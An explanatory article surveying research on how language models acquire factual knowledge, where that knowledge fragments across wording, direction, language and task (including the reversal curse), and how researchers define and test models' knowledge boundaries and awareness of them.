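# Fragmented and overextended knowledge in AI models, and how to test whether they know its limits

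## What it means for a language model to know something

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which token (a word or fragment of a word) should come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them factual questions that they would once have typed into a search engine. A model's knowledge can be fragmented, meaning that it holds a fact but fails to use it when the question changes form. A model can also overgeneralise, stretching what it has learned to cases that the evidence does not cover. The harm from either failure depends partly on whether the model can recognise where its knowledge ends, since users can work around a gap that the model reports. These descriptions all assume some idea of what it means for a model to know something, and researchers have not agreed on one.

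### How facts get into the weights

A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ) over all positions i, where xᵢ is the token at position i and θ denotes the weights. The model learns facts this way, along with grammar and style, because it cannot do well at predicting the word after "The capital of France is" unless its weights link France to Paris. The weights also reflect how often facts appear in the text, and *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies the imbalance between common and rare facts as a primary source of hallucination,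 the confident statement of plausible falsehoods.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (44 million parameters) on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthdate, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. They then tested it on sentence patterns it had never seen for that person, so that reciting a memorised sentence would not help. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its score then plateaued at the level an ideal guesser would reach with those statistics and no information about any individual, which Zucchet and colleagues call the no-knowledge baseline. The model began to link particular people to particular attributes only after this plateau, which lasted longer when the data contained more people.

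During the plateau, the model was building the mechanism it uses to recall facts. Attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, learned to gather the parts of a name and pass them to feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a look-up table. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. On this account, a stored fact is an association that the right cue triggers, and a sensible question may not supply that cue. Models can also lose facts they have stored. The one-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* (2025) kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pre-training, and how often a fact appeared explained only part of the pattern.

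A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from its trained weights, without search or supplied documents. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to leave most of this knowledge in the same place in the model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) copied pieces of internal activity from a model's run on a true statement into its run on a false one, and recorded which pieces pushed the verdict from false towards true. For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting maps for the raw and assistant versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The internal pattern tied to refusing harmful requests did change.

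Adding new facts at this later stage is risky. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts. As the models learned the unfamiliar facts, their accuracy on other facts they had previously known fell by about 15 percentage points. It held steady when the mixture contained only familiar facts. The damage was greater when the new facts resembled ones the model already knew. Once a model had learned that "Bergadena", an invented city with a plausible name, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Training on even millions of facts about random identifiers did almost no harm. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other controlled studies in which training on unknown facts increased hallucination, in both short answers and long-form writing.

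Thinking, the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer, helps with arithmetic, but it also helps a model recall a single fact, even though there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with thinking switched on and off and found two reasons. The first is the extra computation. When the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent without thinking. The second is that thinking brings up related facts, which help the model recall the answer. If the model invents those related facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Models may also be getting less from thinking than they could, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language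 Models* (2026) found that by default they do not think in the way that best retrieves their own facts.

Thinking helps much less when the model has not stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports that in models built to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but could not directly recall, and at most a fifth of those it had apparently not stored. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that thinking raised the share of rare facts from Arabic Wikipedia that Gemma 4 12B knew in Arabic from 6.5 to only 9.0 per cent.

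When a model reads an answer off a web page, the fact comes from its input rather than its weights, which need only supply the ability to read. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) takes this separation to its limit with a model that queries a database whenever it needs a fact. Factual words are skipped when its predictions are scored in training, so training puts little pressure on the model to memorise them. Search extends what a system can answer, but Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that the model still needs self-knowledge to judge when its memory is enough, and which to trust when its memory and a web page disagree.

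### Right, reliable and aware

Suppose someone asks a model which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and it correctly replies "Oasis". One correct reply doesn't show that the model reliably knows the fact, because it might answer differently on the next attempt or get the question wrong when it is worded differently. Even a model that answers correctly every time may be unable to tell that this is one of the questions it gets right.

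One correct answer doesn't show that a model can answer a question reliably, so testing reliability requires asking more than once. Aijaz and colleagues draw eight answers to each question and label the fact known if at least 75 per cent are right, weak if at least 25 per cent are, and unknown otherwise. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can reliably answer and those it cannot, for a stated way of asking. Boundary awareness is the ability to tell which side of that line a question falls on, and to act on it. A model's knowledge and its boundary awareness can grow at different rates. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress on plain factual questions has come from expanding the boundary by adding more facts, and little from better awareness of where it lies.

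Some definitions blur the distinction between knowledge and confidence. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) places the questions a model can confidently answer inside its knowledge boundary. This is convenient for an automatic search, but it makes confidence part of the definition of knowledge, and the cases that matter most are those where a model's confidence doesn't match what it knows.

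In research on models' awareness of what they know, P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer it has given being right, and P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability it assigns, before answering, to knowing the answer. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well a confidence signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. Yona and colleagues show why calibration is not enough with the example of a model that attaches 60 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives users no help in spotting the errors. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and coverage is the share of questions a model does answer. Where wrong answers carry a penalty, answering scores better than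 abstaining only if the probability of being right is above a threshold, t.

Many researchers call any factual error a "hallucination". Kaplan and colleagues use the word for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and Yona and colleagues reserve it for confident errors. The last sense is the most useful here, because a wrong guess does far less damage when the model labels it as a guess.

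### Three boundaries and four kinds of knowledge

A single fixed question is a poor test of reliability because models are sensitive to wording. Yin, Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea of a knowledge boundary for this reason in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) formalized it in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*. For a piece of knowledge k, Q(k) is the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. Testers can only try some of these pairs, and T(k) is the set they try. The model passes on a pair if its probability of giving the right answer is above a cut-off ε.

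Three boundaries follow, each inside the one before. The universal boundary encloses everything that humans know and can put into question-and-answer form. The parametric boundary encloses every k for which this particular model passes on at least one pair in Q(k). The outward boundary, the one testers can observe, encloses every k for which the model passes on all the pairs in T(k). The boundaries divide knowledge into four types, which Li and colleagues illustrate with these examples.

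| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known however asked ("prompt-agnostic") | The model passes on every pair tested | It denies that the earth is flat, even after reading misinformation that says so |
| Known only under some prompts ("prompt-sensitive") | It passes on some pair in Q(k) but fails on some pair tested | After the misinformation it agrees that the earth is flat; told to think step by step, it denies it |
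| Unknown to this model ("model-specific") | It fails on every pair in Q(k) | Asked who is US president after the 2024 election, it names Joe Biden |
| Unknown to everyone ("model-agnostic") | Q(k) is empty | Asked when Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars, it gives the date of the moon landing |

The words "some" and "every" make a fact's row depend on which phrasings the tester includes in T(k). Adding one awkward phrasing can move a fact from the top row to the second without any change in the model. A claim that a model knows something is therefore incomplete without a description of how the testers asked. A verdict that a fact is unknown to the model, the third row, is always provisional, because showing that the fact lies outside the parametric boundary would require trying every possible way of expressing it, which nobody can do.

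The bottom row is the weakest part of the scheme. Its formula selects, from the things humans know, those they do not know, so taken literally it selects nothing. People can also answer the Armstrong question, since they know that he never went to Mars. The preprint, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), acknowledges two further gaps. It does not formally define k, and it assumes that models know nothing that humans do not, though it allows that there may be exceptions.

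### What philosophers would count as knowledge

One might look for the missing definition in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) took five well-known accounts of knowledge and worked out what each would require of a model.

Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief, but he sets a high standard for belief. On his account, a model knows a true claim only if it has high confidence in the claim and in everything that follows from it, and holds no belief that contradicts it. Fierro and colleagues take from Nozick the account of knowledge as justified true belief. This account does not require confidence in the consequences, but the model must have a reason for its belief, such as a sound chain of steps or a training document that states the fact. For Zagzebski, the belief must come from a process that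 aims at the truth. On Austin's pragmatic account, to know something is to hold a belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant neighbouring matters. Williamson treats knowledge as basic and holds that it cannot be broken down into belief plus other conditions. Fierro and colleagues advise against using his account for models, because it would require a separate store of known propositions inside the network, and they know of nobody who has found one.

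Whether a model knows something can depend on which account of knowledge is used. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether platypuses are mammals, and it said yes. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. On Sartwell's account, this contradiction means that the model does not know platypuses are mammals. It does know this on the justified-belief account, because it could correctly explain the classification step by step, and on Austin's account, because its beliefs about mammals work well enough in most cases. Plenty of people would give the same three answers, which is a reason to suspect that Sartwell's standard is too strict for anyone.

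Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. The truth-aiming account had the most support, with 62 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists agreeing with it. Sixty per cent of philosophers rejected Austin's account, although it is the closest to how researchers actually test models. When asked whether language models know anything now, 54 per cent of philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes, while 31 per cent of computer scientists said no and 34 per cent said yes. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory, at 24 per cent of philosophers and 55 per cent of computer scientists. These are opinions from 2024. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers left out the requirement about consequences, so the figures for true belief in particular are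 hard to interpret.

One can test models without settling the dispute. *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats a model's output as a knowledge claim and examines whether the claim has the backing that its tone implies. It leaves aside whether the model has a mind. Defining knowledge in terms of reliable answers also avoids that question, but the definition has trouble with borderline cases.

### Hard cases for the boundary

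Sartwell would say that a lucky guess is not a belief, and Nozick that it has no justification. Repeated sampling filters out most lucky guesses. In the data of Aijaz and colleagues, occasional right answers appeared for 2 to 9 per cent of the facts they labelled unknown, and the labels rightly ignore these answers. Sampling cannot detect a guess that is right every time. A model that infers someone's native language from their surname will give the same answer on all eight tries, and will often be right. Fierro and colleagues describe a control for this, which is to discard any fact that the model can still predict without the critical part of the question (here, the name).

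Facts that change after training cause a different problem. A model that names Joe Biden as the current US president may do so reliably, however the question is worded, and a few years earlier it would have been right. The answer became wrong without any change to the model's weights, so a knowledge boundary needs a date. The end of the training data is only a rough guide to that date. Li and colleagues note that Llama 2, whose training data runs to 2022, tends to answer as if it were an earlier year, such as 2019.

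There are no facts to know about an invented person, so the no-knowledge baseline gives an exact standard for what a model should do. It should fall back on the general statistics and favour no particular answer beyond them. The small model of Zucchet and colleagues failed to meet this standard. As soon as it began to learn about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who were not there. It was less confident about them than about the people it had seen, so its confidence partly reflected what it did not know.

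Questions can lack an answer for different reasons. The Armstrong question rests on a false premise, and a model that knows the history of space flight has the knowledge to reject it. Other questions are ambiguous, and the sensible response is to ask what the user means. Others are open, and the right answer is that nobody knows. "I don't know" is a poor reply to a question with a false premise, and a misleading reply to an open question because it suggests that someone else might know. According to *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, methods that teach models to refuse mostly fail to separate what the model does not know from what nobody knows.

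The hardest case is a fact that a model can recite in a familiar passage but cannot produce when asked. Calderon and colleagues cut off Wikipedia passages just before a fact and had models complete them. They count a fact as stored if the model completes the passage correctly, and as known only if the model also correctly answers four questions about it, two in each direction (from band to club and from club to band, in the Oasis case). The strongest models stored 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts, but when they answered without thinking, they did not know between a quarter and a third.

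Aijaz and colleagues report much worse results than Calderon and colleagues. The five open models they tested did not know 67 to 93 per cent of 791,060 facts, depending on the model and the language. Much of the difference is probably because Calderon and colleagues tested larger commercial models on comparatively prominent facts. But the methods also differ. Aijaz and colleagues asked one question per fact in each language and never supplied the original passage, so some of the facts they count as missing may be stored in the weights. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot retrieve, and argue that the distinction makes no practical difference. That is reasonable for a user with a single question, but the distinction matters a lot to a developer, because more training data will not help a model retrieve what it already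 holds.

### Too narrow and too wide

Suppose a woman learns that the bakery on her corner closes on Mondays. She gives the right day when asked when the bakery closes, but she doesn't think of it when asked which nearby shops are shut on Mondays, and the following Monday she walks there to buy bread. She applies what she knows too narrowly. If she also tells a visitor that no bakery in town opens on Mondays, she is applying the same knowledge too widely, because she has only checked one.

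Fragmentation occurs when a model can use a piece of knowledge in one form, language, direction or task but not in another. Overgeneralisation occurs when a model asserts or applies something more broadly than the evidence or its training supports. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, fragmentation belongs with the things known only under some prompts. The scheme has no category for overgeneralisation, because it sorts true pieces of knowledge by whether a model can produce them, and an unsupported claim such as "no bakery in town opens on a Monday" is not knowledge. The two failures therefore call for different tests. A tester can find fragmentation by asking for the same fact in several ways, but finding overgeneralisation requires asking about other cases the claim covers, such as the other bakeries in town.

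## Fragmented knowledge, or facts usable in one form but not another

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Language models often cannot reverse a fact in this way. This failure, called the reversal curse, is one of the best-known kinds of fragmentation. Later experiments have found similar failures when the language, the question format or the task changes.

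### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on invented facts about invented people. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new texts. Some facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, always in the same order. When the question followed that order, the model was right 50 per cent of the time for facts that began with the name and 97 per cent of the time for facts that began with the description. When the question reversed the order, the model scored 0.0 and 0.1 per cent respectively, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Using other model sizes, a larger dataset and extra facts in both orders did not help.

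The researchers found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. The researchers then took the pairs it had produced and asked for the child of each parent. GPT-4 succeeded for only 33 per cent, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. Texts about celebrities probably mention their parents far more often than texts about the parents mention the celebrities, but this explanation is hard to check because OpenAI has not published the training data. GPT-4 easily reverses the fact when the prompt contains it, so the models do not lack the logic to do so.

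Some models often fail to give consistent answers when a question is reversed. *The Queen of England is not England's Queen* (Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) counted a model as coherent if it said that Malta's capital was Berlin and then, when asked which country has Berlin as its capital, said Malta, even though both answers are false. The models tested were small and are now old, and the best of them was coherent 17 per cent of the time.

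A statement does not always imply its reverse. For example, a dog is a mammal, but a mammal is not necessarily a dog. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by pairing a relation with its proper inverse, such as "is the mother of" with "is a child of". Swapping the two names while keeping the same relation can test for the opposite error, over-reversal, in which a model infers a reverse statement that the original does not support. A model that reversed every statement would avoid the reversal curse, but it would overgeneralise.

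The reversal curse follows from the way models learn. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but it need not make A more probable after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model that stores its associations in a single table of weights. One block of the table links A to B, and another links B to A. Training only on forward facts fills in the forward block and leaves the reverse block at zero.

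Developers can get around this by hiding some of the words in a sentence and training the model to fill them in, so that it sometimes has to predict A from B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this method on facts about fictional celebrities, each shown to the models in only one order. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered 45 per cent of the reverse questions after this training and almost none after ordinary next-token training. BERT-Large, an older model that learns by filling in gaps, answered 86 per cent. When the hidden words never included A, both scores fell to zero.

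This training did not seem to make the models store each fact in a single form that worked in both directions. In each network, the activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. In Gemma, a linear classifier could not distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the two directions as separate entries, although a linear test could have missed a more complicated link between them.

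### Facts that models store but cannot recall

A model that fails a reverse question may lack the fact, or it may hold the fact but be unable to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of Wikipedia facts, to separate these cases. It has ten questions for each fact. Two storage questions supply the original passage. In one, the model completes the passage, and in the other, it reads the passage and then answers a direct question. Four knowledge questions omit the passage and use two wordings for each direction. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions. The researchers chose facts whose answers are hard to guess and do not change over time.

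Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI each answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, though the storage results use only the answers without thinking. A model passes a question if it gives more correct than incorrect responses. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of the two storage questions, and as known if it passes all four knowledge questions.

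These rules underlie the earlier finding that the strongest models store nearly all the facts but cannot directly recall a quarter to a third of them. With thinking, they still could not recall 11 to 12 per cent. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which were among the leading systems of late 2025. More than 70 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to recall stored facts.

Making a model larger helps it store facts more than it helps it recall them. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not stored fell from 85 per cent at one billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion, while a growing share of errors involved facts the model had stored but could not recall.

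The models had the most trouble with rare facts and reverse questions. The researchers used page views to measure rarity, comparing the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-viewed, but the difference in recall was much larger. The table shows the share of stored facts that each model recalled without thinking, and how much thinking narrowed the gap.

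| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Gap | Gap with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular and rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 63.3% | about 21 points | 12.5 points |
| Forward and reverse questions, GPT-5 | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points | 2 points |

Thinking recovered roughly half of the stored facts that models could not recall directly, and it helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones. It also made the models more consistent across attempts, which suggests it did not work merely by producing a wider range of guesses.

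### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact needs only one pass out of two to count as stored, but four out of four to count as known. This difference could create a gap by itself, as a simple calculation shows. (The calculation is not from Calderon and colleagues.) Suppose a model passes every question with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and finds the knowledge questions no harder than the storage questions. Then:

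- P(stored) = 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99
- P(known) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

Even if recall were no harder than storage, the model would, by this calculation, appear to store 99 per cent of the facts and be unable to recall a third of them. These figures are close to the real results.

A model's results on different questions about the same fact are not independent. If GPT-5's successes on forward and reverse questions were independent, it would recall about 61 per cent of its stored facts in both directions (0.829 × 0.74). The strongest models recalled at least 66 per cent in both directions, so their forward and reverse failures tend to involve the same facts. If a model passed either all of a fact's questions or none of them, the definitions would create no gap. The definitions probably account for part of the gap, but the published figures do not show how much.

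The definitions could also exaggerate the contrast between rare and popular facts. Suppose a model has a 0.93 chance of passing any one question about a popular fact and a 0.77 chance for a rare one. If the questions were independent, the model would store 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.7 per cent of the rare ones, almost the same shares as Gemini 3 Pro. It would know 75 per cent of the popular facts and only 35 per cent of the rare ones. A five-point gap in storage would become a 40-point gap in knowledge, even though the only difference was that rare facts were harder on every question. The results show that rare facts are harder for models, but the wider gap in recall is not good evidence that the difficulty lies in retrieval.

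One way to find out would be to compare single questions. WikiProfile already contains a suitable pair, the direct question and a storage question that puts the original passage in front of it. The difference between a model's scores on the two would measure how much the passage helps, without needing an "any" or "all" rule.

The definitions do not explain the gap between forward and reverse questions, since each direction has two questions and the same pass mark. They do not explain the benefit of thinking either, because the models faced the same knowledge questions under the same rules with thinking on and off. Thinking rescued a much smaller share of the facts that a model had not stored, but this is weaker evidence, because a model may already pass three of the four questions about a stored fact and need only one more.

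In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were easier than the forward ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions and only have difficulty retrieving it. But a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so a model that had learned only the forward link could still answer correctly by checking each option. If the options for who played their first gig at the Boardwalk include Oasis, the model only needs to know where Oasis first played.

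### One fact, six kinds of question

Even when the direction stays the same, a model may be able to use a fact in one kind of question but not in another. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, studied this in OLMo 3, whose developers have published copies saved at many points during training. They tracked 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments musicians play, across 105 of these copies. They tested each fact in six formats, which they call tasks: continuing a plain sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, picking the right option, picking the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true.

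If all six tasks drew on the same stored fact, a model that could use the fact in one task should be able to use it in every other task it had learned to do. Let E(f, t) be the point in training at which fact f first becomes usable in task t. The prediction is:

E(f, t) ≤ max(earliest E(f, t′) for any other task t′, point at which the model becomes competent at t)

The prediction failed for 47.9 per cent of 1,031 pairs of a fact and a task in the 7-billion-parameter version, and for 50.3 per cent of the pairs in a 32-billion-parameter version. Which task came first also mattered. Excluding true-or-false judgements, facts that the model could already produce became usable in another task on time in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 42 per cent for facts that it could only recognise among options. This makes sense, since recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing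 one.

The figure of 47.9 per cent probably overstates how fragmented the facts are. The researchers treat a model as competent at a task once it can handle a quarter of the facts, so some failures may be facts that became usable slightly later, while the model was still learning the task. They also score only the first token of the correct answer, and its average probability over ten wordings, adjusted for guessing, must exceed 0.6. A model may know France's capital and still give "Paris" a low probability after "The capital city of France is", because "a" or "located" could also come next. Continuing a plain sentence had the lowest success rate of any task, at 31.9 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent for picking the right option. The measure can also credit a model with a fact it doesn't know, since a model that answers "San" might be about to name either San José or San Salvador.

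The same study also offers evidence that does not depend on when facts appear. Elhelo and colleagues searched older models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families for small groups of components that a model needed for one fact in one task and for little else, then switched those components off. In one set of results, on countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, this reduced accuracy on the targeted fact and task by between 29 and 89 per cent. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, fell by at most 8 per cent.

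They also ran the test in reverse. They replaced the country's name in the question with meaningless letters, then copied in the activity that the chosen components had shown on the original question. This restored between 69 and 102 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the components carry much of what the model needs to answer.

This does not mean that the model keeps six complete copies of every fact. The search rewarded groups of components that affected one task but not the others, so it would favour separate parts wherever they existed. Elhelo and colleagues say they do not know how many such groups support a fact. They also restricted this experiment to facts that the models could use well in every task, so it provides little evidence about the facts that models struggle with.

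### Knowledge tied to a language or a style

The actor Tobias Meister usually voices Brad Pitt in the German versions of his films. Many German websites mention this, but few pages in other languages do. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) used facts like this to test whether models can recall in one language what they learned in another. They chose 384 facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, and asked about each fact in all 12.

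On facts it got right in the original language, GPT-4o averaged 67 per cent across all 12 languages, the best result of the eight models. That average includes the original language, where success is automatic, so its rate in the other 11 was about 64 per cent. When the facts that models missed in the original language are also counted, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, at 41.6 per cent. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

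Facts moved more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro answered in Indonesian every question that it had answered in German, but it could use only 23.5 per cent of its Portuguese knowledge in Japanese. The figures for individual pairs rest on few facts (German supplied only 16), but the pattern fits earlier research. Telling the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash which language a fact came from raised its average from 62 to 70 per cent, and giving it the title of the original article raised it to 76 per cent. In at least some of the failures, therefore, the model had the fact but did not retrieve it.

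Even within one language, a change in the style of the surrounding text can make a model worse at recalling what it has learned. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models*, inserted random strings of tokens into either Wikipedia articles or simple stories. The model learned to complete the strings, but did much worse when the start of a string appeared in the other kind of text. The researchers then added half of the strings to the other kind of text and tested the model on the remaining half. Performance came close to normal only when each added string appeared there at least 2,048 times, a quarter as often as in its original setting. Real facts may well transfer more easily, because random strings have no meaning to connect them to anything else.

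### Combining facts and changing them

To answer "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?", a model has to work out who the friend is and then recall that person's date of birth. Writing down the friend's name first splits this into two easy questions, but the model has difficulty when it must answer immediately. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of models' internal activity have found that a model often identifies the intermediate person (here, the friend) correctly, but its later layers then fail to use the result.

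In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered about 97 per cent of one-step questions but only about 1 per cent of two-step questions. The researchers then added two-step facts about some of the people to the training text, trying nine combinations of formats. With the best combination, a GPT-2 model correctly answered 76 per cent of new two-step questions about those people, but still only about 1 per cent of those about everyone else. The models had not learned a general method of combining facts.

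Larger models do better, though not reliably. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested a range of models on people's birth years. All of them answered at least 99 per cent of the one-step questions correctly. On the simplest two-step questions, only the largest standard models, with eight billion parameters, reached about 50 per cent, and most of the others scored close to chance. When 500 tokens of background text were added, even the largest models lost most of their advantage over chance.

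Commercial models have made more progress. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent correctly, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

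Success also seems to depend on how the model learned the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B could not combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but sometimes could when one was real. A real fact may have appeared in many settings during pre-training, which would give the model more ways to recall it.

How training data divides up information also matters. In *EpiK-Eval*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on short stories, either whole or with each sentence as a separate document. The models trained on separate sentences were much worse at recalling the stories, but when they did recall one correctly, they reasoned about it just as well as the models trained on whole stories.

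Changing a network's design may help it combine facts more readily. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built networks that process the input twice and carry the middle item (the friend, in the example above) from the first pass to the second. Two of their three designs learned to answer almost all two-step questions about unfamiliar middle items, while a standard network answered almost none. But the designs succeeded only when the researchers trained them to predict only the answer. When the researchers trained them to predict every token, as developers do with real language models, accuracy rose and then declined.

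Fragmentation also makes a model difficult to correct. Researchers can edit a fact by changing a small number of weights, for example to move a company's headquarters from Paris to Madrid. The edited model may then give Madrid as the headquarters but still give France as the country. Elhelo and colleagues cite research showing that edits often fail to carry over to related questions, and that a fact edited in one format may remain unchanged in others.

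Their own experiments show how reasoning can bring back a fact that someone has tried to remove. They switched off the components that Gemma 2 9B used in particular tasks to recall which country a landmark is in. Accuracy fell by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. Switching off components that the model used for a different task lowered accuracy by at most 8 per cent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 per cent with reasoning. This suggests that reasoning helps partly by drawing on stores that the model uses for several tasks. It also means that a direct question is a poor test of whether a model has lost a fact.

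### Definitions without application

The same problem can affect concepts as well as facts. In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and afterwards correctly said that its own line did not rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40 per cent of those that involved editing one. They misclassified about 28 per cent of examples. The researchers reported this as a failure rate of 0.55 because guessing would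 get half of these questions right, so they doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a person would not produce this combination of successes and failures. They say exams work for people because anyone who can define a concept clearly has almost always understood it. A model that can define a concept without understanding it would pass the same exam and mislead the examiner. The general point is sound, but they did not give the same tasks to people. Their evidence about people consists of selected examples that they judged a person would get right, and teachers will have met students who can recite a definition but not apply it.

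The researchers also asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether the examples it had produced fit the concept. After undoing the same doubling, the models' answers contradicted their earlier ones about 11 per cent of the time on average. The rate was about 32 per cent for GPT-4o and under 2 per cent for o3-mini, an OpenAI model built to think. Newer models that think by default may therefore be more consistent, although another thinking model in the study, DeepSeek-R1, was among the worst at editing examples.

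### Why training leaves knowledge in pieces

Models might fragment their knowledge because their networks cannot share it between forms, or because they can but training fails to make them do so. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) tested this by giving models several complete copies of their vocabulary. The word "apple", for example, had a different token in each copy. If the original vocabulary has V tokens, token t becomes token jV + t in copy j, where j starts at 0. The training text used every copy equally. The copies were like languages with identical grammar and meanings but no words in common. A model that detected this shared structure could learn everything once and use it in every copy.

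The models did not do this, and learning became slower as the number of copies grew. With eight copies, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to predict text as accurately as the same model with one copy. Longer training did not remove the difference. Across six model sizes, up to about one billion parameters, models with more copies ended up making worse predictions.

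The copies seem to have competed for space in the weights. The model learned English less well when the second copy contained real language. When the researchers filled that copy with random noise, which contains nothing to learn, the model learned English as efficiently as it did with English alone.

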